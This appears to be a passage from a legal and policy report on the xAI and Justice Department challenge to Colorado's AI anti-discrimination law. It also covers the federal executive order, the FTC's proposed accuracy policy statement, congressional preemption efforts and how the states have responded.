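The new law no longer contains the diversity exception that the department challenged, or the duty of care that it said forced discrimination. The department could make a similar argument against the new section on liability, saying that developers will adjust results by race to avoid discrimination suits. But it would then in effect be challenging Colorado's general anti-discrimination laws, which apply whether or not a company uses AI. Colorado also has a separate law against unfair discrimination by insurers' algorithms, but the insurance commissioner enforces it and is not a defendant.

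Without these claims, the department could lose its place in the case, which depends on xAI's equal-protection claim. If xAI's amended complaint leaves that claim out, Colorado can argue that the department no longer has a right to take part. In a 2025 case about pet food, the Supreme Court held that a federal court can lose its power over a case when the plaintiff amends the complaint to remove the federal claims. Colorado could say the same logic applies here.

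The department could reply that it joined properly and that, in the Pasadena school case, the Supreme Court let the government continue after the students' claims had ended. But the government was still arguing about segregation in that case, whereas the equal-protection dispute in Colorado would be over. The department could still support xAI's speech claim by filing a statement of interest, but not as a party.

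### Does the 2026 law still apply to xAI?

xAI can challenge the new law only if the law arguably applies to it. For the Grok app, xAI could probably avoid that by adding a sentence to its use policy to qualify for the exclusion for chatbots. One other condition is less certain. The chatbot must not be configured "by a person" for consequential decisions, and a customer is a person too.

The business products are harder to exclude, but whether the law covers them depends largely on how xAI sells them. If xAI advertises Grok to mortgage brokers as a way to rate loan applications, it must give them documents. If it sells a Denver broker a general license that never mentions lending, it is unclear whether it must do the same. If a software firm builds Grok into a loan-screening product without xAI's actual knowledge, xAI does not count as a developer of that product.

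xAI therefore has an awkward choice. The more it limits how customers may use Grok, the fewer duties it has, but the harder it becomes to show that the law harms it. xAI could answer that giving up customers to avoid a law is itself a harm. That would be more persuasive if it named a Colorado customer that uses Grok for consequential decisions.

### What outside lawyers expect

EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) concludes that the changes "may make some or all of the claims moot". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says the case may continue because xAI has signaled that it will file another motion. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026) reports that both xAI and the Justice Department "are expected to challenge" the 2026 law, without saying who expects it.

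Neither xAI nor the department seems to have announced its plans, and Weiser's office does not appear to have said whether it will argue that the case is moot. As of November 16, the docket showed no amended complaint.

### Where the case could go

If xAI continues, it will probably file a narrower complaint together with its injunction motion. Both would most naturally focus on the disclosure claim. xAI lost in Minnesota largely because it had waited too long, but delay should not hurt it in Colorado, where the court set the schedule. It would still have to show irreparable harm. Courts often presume such harm when a law violates free speech, though the Minnesota judge found none in a case that also involved speech. The losing side could immediately appeal the injunction ruling to the Tenth Circuit.

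Colorado could ask the judge to dismiss the claims about the duty of care and the diversity exception as moot, and argue that xAI has no right to bring the others. If xAI relied on its original complaint, these arguments would probably end most of the case.

xAI could also simply withdraw. Because Colorado has not answered the complaint, xAI can drop its claims without the judge's permission and may sue again later. It would probably give up the ban on enforcement by doing so, but if the final rules turned out to ask little of developers, that might be cheaper than continuing.

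A settlement could focus on how the law applies to a general-purpose model. For example, the attorney general might agree that a license that doesn't mention lending does not make xAI responsible for a broker's use of Grok. The final rules could set the same limit for every developer, which would leave less to settle. But the attorney general cannot change the statute, and the Justice Department's own claims would continue unless the department agreed to end them or the judge dismissed them.

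The legislature returns in January and could amend the law again. If it did so after xAI had won a preliminary injunction, the case might become moot before a final judgment, in which case xAI could not make the state pay its legal fees. The Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that Virginia drivers in that position could not recover their fees.

xAI also has a reason not to ask for too much. The same act repeals the 2024 law and creates the 2026 law. If xAI persuaded a judge that the whole act was invalid, Colorado could argue that the repeal had failed as well and that the 2024 law was back in force.

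## What part does the case play in the federal effort against state AI laws?

On December 11, 2025, four months before xAI sued, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directs federal agencies to resist state AI laws until Congress sets a national standard. Colorado's 2024 law is the only state law the order mentions. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), warns that the law could compel AI models to give false answers so that no protected group experiences a "differential treatment or impact". The order leaves out the word "unlawful", which comes just before "differential" in the Colorado statute.

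### What the order has produced

The order assigns work to four agencies and asks the president's advisers to write a proposal for Congress.

| Task | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: a task force to challenge state laws | January 10, 2026 | Created on January 9 |
| Commerce Department: a list of "onerous" state laws | March 11 | Unpublished as of June 22 |
| Commerce Department: conditions on broadband money | March 11 | Unpublished as of June 22 |
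| Federal Trade Commission (FTC): a statement on state laws and deception | March 11 | Proposal released on July 1 |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC): a proceeding on a national disclosure rule | 90 days after the Commerce list | Not yet due as of June 22 |
| Advisers: a proposal for Congress | No date | Framework released on March 20 |

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, noted in June that only the Justice Department had met its deadline. The Commerce Department does not appear to have published its list since then, which holds up other parts of the plan. The FCC's 90 days begin only when the list comes out, and the broadband conditions are supposed to apply to the states on it.

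The order would make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible, as far as federal law allows, for money from the $42.45 billion federal broadband program that is left over for purposes other than building networks. S&P Global Market Intelligence reported in March 2026 that about $21 billion was going to building networks. Federal law may not allow much of this restriction, because the Supreme Court held in 1981 that Congress must state the conditions on federal grants clearly, so that states know what they are agreeing to, and Congress created this program in 2021 without mentioning AI laws.

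Agencies must also consider attaching conditions to their other grants. A state might have to promise not to enforce an AI law while it receives the money, if the law is on the Commerce list or the task force has challenged it. Colorado's law could therefore be covered even without a list. According to KUNC's *Trump cites Colorado in new executive order* (2025), Weiser wrote to congressional leaders shortly before Trump signed the order that he was dismayed by the threat to Colorado's funding, although he conceded that the law needed improvement.

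The Justice Department's memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) created the task force, with the attorney general or a designee as chair. Its sole job is to challenge state AI laws. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that a separate group, formed in November 2026, coordinates the department's own civil and criminal cases involving AI. It is unclear whether the Colorado case belongs to the litigation task force. Jenner & Block noted that the department did not mention the task force when it announced that it was joining xAI, and that its complaint does not discuss effects on other states, one of the order's main objections to state AI laws.

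### Why the order cannot cancel a state law

Federal law overrides state law when the two conflict, which lawyers call preemption. Only the Constitution, treaties, acts of Congress and regulations that Congress has authorized can do this. Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* points out that an executive order does not preempt anything by itself. An executive order instructs people who work for the president, so it does not bind Colorado's attorney general.

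The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had directed state courts to reconsider the cases of 51 Mexican prisoners to comply with a ruling of the International Court of Justice. Texas refused to reconsider the case of José Medellín, who was on death row. The Court sided with Texas because neither the treaties involved nor any statute gave the president power to impose such a duty on the states.

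The task force therefore has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law. The order suggests arguing that states are regulating interstate commerce or that federal regulations already preempt their laws. Neither argument is easy to win, because the Supreme Court narrowed the first in the California pork case and Congress has passed few laws on AI for a state to conflict with. In Colorado, the department relied on equal protection instead.

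That choice limits the case's value as a model. In March, Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) listed California's and New York's laws on the safety of the most advanced AI models among the likely first targets, along with Colorado's law. The California and New York laws address catastrophic risks rather than discrimination, so a victory over Colorado's diversity exception would barely affect them. If a company sued over those laws without an equal-protection claim, the department would also lack the automatic right to join that it had in Denver.

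The FCC could also have difficulty overriding state AI laws, because it regulates communications and it is doubtful that these include AI models. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for State AI Regulation* cites a 2016 decision in which an appeals court rejected the commission's attempt to override North Carolina and Tennessee laws restricting city-run broadband networks.

### The FTC's theory

The FTC, which enforces federal consumer-protection law, has produced the most original legal argument to come out of the order. Its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is based on section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. The agency's two commissioners voted unanimously to release the proposal on July 1, 2026, and the FTC took public comments until July 31.

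The FTC reasons that customers expect a model to aim for the best answer because AI companies advertise their products as accurate. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* reports that the agency cites Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which markets Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". Under this reasoning, a company that secretly trains its model to pursue some other goal deceives its customers, and a state requirement to do so is no defense. Ordinary errors do not count as deception. The FTC's example of deception, quoted in Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), is a company that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct what the developer considers "historical injustices".

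Colorado is the FTC's main example of a state that might be forcing companies to deceive. In its announcement, the FTC accuses Colorado's AI law of coercing companies into changing their models' output to serve "the state's ideological objectives". Stateline's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) pointed out that Colorado had already repealed its ban on algorithmic discrimination. In a footnote quoted by PPC Land, the FTC acknowledges that Colorado "materially revised" the law but contends that the new version "poses many of the same concerns". According to Arnold & Porter, the concern is that a developer could still be liable when a customer uses its product to discriminate.

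A developer would deceive lenders if it advertised a tool to them as the most accurate on the market but secretly added points to Black applicants' scores so that approval rates looked even. The FTC's theory fits that case well, but neither of Colorado's AI laws requires the extra points, and fair-lending law generally forbids them. If Grok tended to understate income from part-time jobs and xAI corrected the error, Grok would become more accurate, and the correction would deceive nobody.

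Disclosure removes most of the remaining conflict. The FTC accepts that a company may pursue goals other than accuracy if it tells customers prominently enough, and a line buried in the terms of service would not qualify. Colorado does not stop companies from telling customers. Its 2024 law would have required developers to tell business customers what they had done to reduce discrimination, which makes it hard to argue that the law would cause secret adjustments.

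Arnold & Porter suggest the FTC could reply that a state law may be invalid if it obstructs the purpose of a federal one, even where a company can obey both, and that pressure from Colorado could make hidden changes more likely. This argument is weaker because it assumes that developers would respond to a state law by breaking a federal law they could easily follow.

EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, argues that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC the judge of which AI answers are accurate enough. EPIC (2026) argues that the FTC has no power to preempt state laws and has not shown why obeying them is deceptive. The FTC would probably answer that it is only policing misleading advertising.

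xAI has an awkward interest in this dispute. It argues in Denver that its choices in building Grok are protected speech. If that is right, the federal government would also have trouble punishing xAI for them. If it is wrong, a future FTC could use the same theory against a "truth-seeking" chatbot whose developer had quietly adjusted its politics.

The FTC does not appear to have adopted a final statement. Even a final statement would only announce how the commission interprets an existing law, and a court could disagree. Noah Kenney, an AI governance consultant who commented on the proposal, told Stateline that its real effect is "signaling and pressure, not legal preemption".

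The FTC took a more modest position on state law in a separate statement on August 7. In it, the commission gave up bringing its own disparate-impact claims, Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* reports. The FTC wrote that the statement "does not preempt federal, state, or local laws", but warned that complying with those laws would not necessarily protect a company from the FTC.

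### What Congress has done

Congress could override state AI laws, which the president cannot do on his own. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing those laws as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That November, 36 state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress to oppose any such ban, according to Weaver and Cease in *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity, By The Numbers*.

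Trump's order tried to revive the idea in a milder form. It told his advisers to propose a law that would preempt conflicting state rules, except otherwise lawful ones on child safety, data centers and a state's own use of AI. The White House published its framework on March 20, 2026. It asked Congress to preempt state laws that did not fit the administration's approach and to pass protections for children, intellectual property and free speech, according to Fortune (2026). Technology companies and investors praised it. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reports that lawmakers in states with strong AI laws objected that it would stop them from enforcing rules on safety and discrimination.

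In June, a House Democrat and a House Republican released a draft bill. It would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks and bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Leading Democrats and Republicans attacked it, Fortune reported.

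That wording might not have covered most of Colorado's 2026 law. A lender's notice to a rejected borrower, for example, concerns the use of a model, not its development. It is less clear whether the wording would have covered the documents that xAI must give its customers, since they describe training data as well as proper uses. It would most clearly have covered the 2024 law's duty of reasonable care, at least where that duty pushed developers to retrain their models.

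Congress does not appear to have passed a law that broadly preempts state AI laws. Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections and take over in January 2027. That makes a broad ban on state laws less likely, but it doesn't make a strong federal standard much more likely, because Trump could veto one. Attorney General Todd Blanche said in September that the country did not need new AI laws (Charles, 2026, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*).

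### The record in court

So far, the Justice Department appears to have joined one lawsuit against a state AI law, in Colorado, and filed a statement in another, in Minnesota. It does not appear to have started any case of its own. No court has ruled for or against it on whether a state AI law is valid. The department's best result is the April 27 order, which Colorado agreed to.

xAI itself has sued over three state AI laws. Judges have refused it preliminary injunctions against two of them, California's rule on disclosing training data and Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, and xAI has appealed both refusals. It also seeks an injunction in Colorado, where no judge has ruled on the request.

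The Minnesota law, House File 1606, forbids anyone who controls a website, app or other software from letting users turn ordinary pictures of people into realistic nude images. A violation can cost up to $500,000, whether or not the company knew what the user was doing. xAI says it already bans such images, and it argues that the law restricts speech based on content and is too broad.

xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect, and asked for an emergency order two days later. Judge Donovan Frank refused that order on July 31 because so long a delay suggested that the harm was not immediate. The Justice Department filed its statement of interest on August 18, the day before a hearing on the injunction. News reports described this as support for xAI, but the department took no position on whether Frank should grant the injunction, according to Constantin (2026), in *The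 Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban*. It argued that Minnesota's law goes further than federal law, and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry.

Frank refused the injunction on September 4. He found that xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm, and that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply" toward the state, according to AI Challenge Watch. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, so his decision can't be used to predict how its speech claim would fare. xAI appealed the same day to the federal appeals court for Minnesota and nearby states, which does not appear to have ruled. That court could uphold the refusal based on the delay alone.

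The statement in Minnesota is hard to reconcile with the administration's promises. Fortune reported that the White House said it would not target state laws meant to prevent fraud or to protect consumers and children. A ban on making fake nude pictures of real people seems to be such a law. Colorado's 2024 law was also one, at least by its official title, "Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence".

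### Did federal pressure change state laws?

Federal threats can lead states to change their laws even without a court victory. Colorado replaced its law five months after the executive order and five weeks after xAI sued. Other states may have decided to avoid the same trouble. In Bloomberg Government's *State Efforts to Regulate AI Hiring Pivot After Trump Pushback*, Michelle Maldonado, a Democratic state delegate in Virginia, said in 2025 that she was "not intimidated" but that lawmakers had "to be practical", and she suggested narrower bills on transparency. Trump's AI Action Plan had threatened states' federal funding in July 2025, months before the executive order.

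Colorado is nevertheless a poor example of this effect. Polis already wanted changes to the 2024 law on the day he signed it. In May 2025 his spokesman said he supported the House's proposed ban on state AI laws, according to Westword, so he agreed with Republicans in Washington well before the order. Polis and Weiser also asked for a delay that May, before the Action Plan existed. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* notes that Colorado delayed the law in August, a month after the plan. Colorado would probably have passed a weaker law in 2026 even without the federal pressure, because nearly everyone who had to approve it already wanted one.

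The stronger evidence of federal influence is in the subjects other states choose to regulate. Tyler Thompson, a Denver lawyer who follows technology law, told Stateline that he expects states to concentrate on deepfakes, children's safety, chatbots and data centers, where the political parties often agree. Colorado's legislature passed its Chatbot Safety Act in the same year that it cut back its rules on AI discrimination. But lawmakers might have moved to these subjects anyway. Virginia's Republican governor, for instance, vetoed a bill on AI decisions before Trump announced any of these measures.

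There is little sign that states have stopped regulating AI. They enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50 percent more than the year before, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence, which cites the tracking firm Multistate.ai. Trump signed the order late in 2025, so this number can't show whether the order had any effect. For 2026, Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes some states narrowing their first AI laws while others expand them, and PPC Land lists a comprehensive new law in Connecticut and narrower ones in California and Vermont.

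### How the states have answered

Resistance to the federal effort does not closely follow party lines. In early 2026, 50 Republican state lawmakers signed a letter to the White House opposing the effort to override state AI laws. One of them, Thad Claggett of Ohio, told Axios that he would keep working on his own AI bill and would ask for the White House's views only when the bill was ready.

Twenty-six attorneys general from both parties urged Congress on September 24 to create comprehensive rules for developing AI, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026). This is consistent with the letter that 36 attorneys general sent the year before, because a state can want federal rules and still object to losing its own laws before those rules exist.

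States can also use laws they passed long before modern AI. On October 14, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own state courts, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* that the suits rely on state bans on unfair and deceptive business practices. The FTC's proposal rests on much the same idea, that a company's advertising can make its hidden choices about a model illegal. A federal ban that covered only AI-specific state laws would probably not block these suits.

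### One national rule?

The best argument for a single national rule is cost. A developer usually sells the same model across the country, and 50 sets of documents and deadlines would be expensive, especially for small companies, without making anyone much safer. Kara Lowe, head of a Kansas City technology council, told S&P Global Market Intelligence in 2025 that local chief executives found it hard to innovate without knowing what the rules would be. A large state can also end up setting policy for other states, because developers may find it cheaper to change a model once than to keep a separate version.

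Supporters add that existing laws already protect people from discrimination. The office of Rep. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, made this point in a letter to the Commerce Department and asked it to consider Colorado's 2024 law in its review. General anti-discrimination laws cover many AI decisions. But federal agencies, including the FTC, have been withdrawing from disparate-impact cases, so the remaining protection increasingly depends on private lawsuits and the states.

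The argument against a national rule is mostly an argument against preempting state laws without replacing them. *Technology Federalism* (Kohler, 2025) describes states as the first to regulate new technologies when Congress is slow. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* argues that Congress can also learn from state laws. Colorado's experience supports this. The state learned that its own officials were unwilling to enforce the 2024 law's annual impact assessments and broad duty of care, and it replaced them with notices and human review. The law would have been much harder to correct if Congress had adopted it for the whole country.

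The strength of the argument for uniform rules depends on what a law regulates. Building a model is a national activity, so one federal rule for testing and documenting models would save developers a lot of repeated work. But rejecting a tenant in Denver is a local decision, and states have long had housing and employment laws that go further than the federal ones. Landlords and employers already deal with those differences, and using software does not seem a good reason to exempt a landlord from them.
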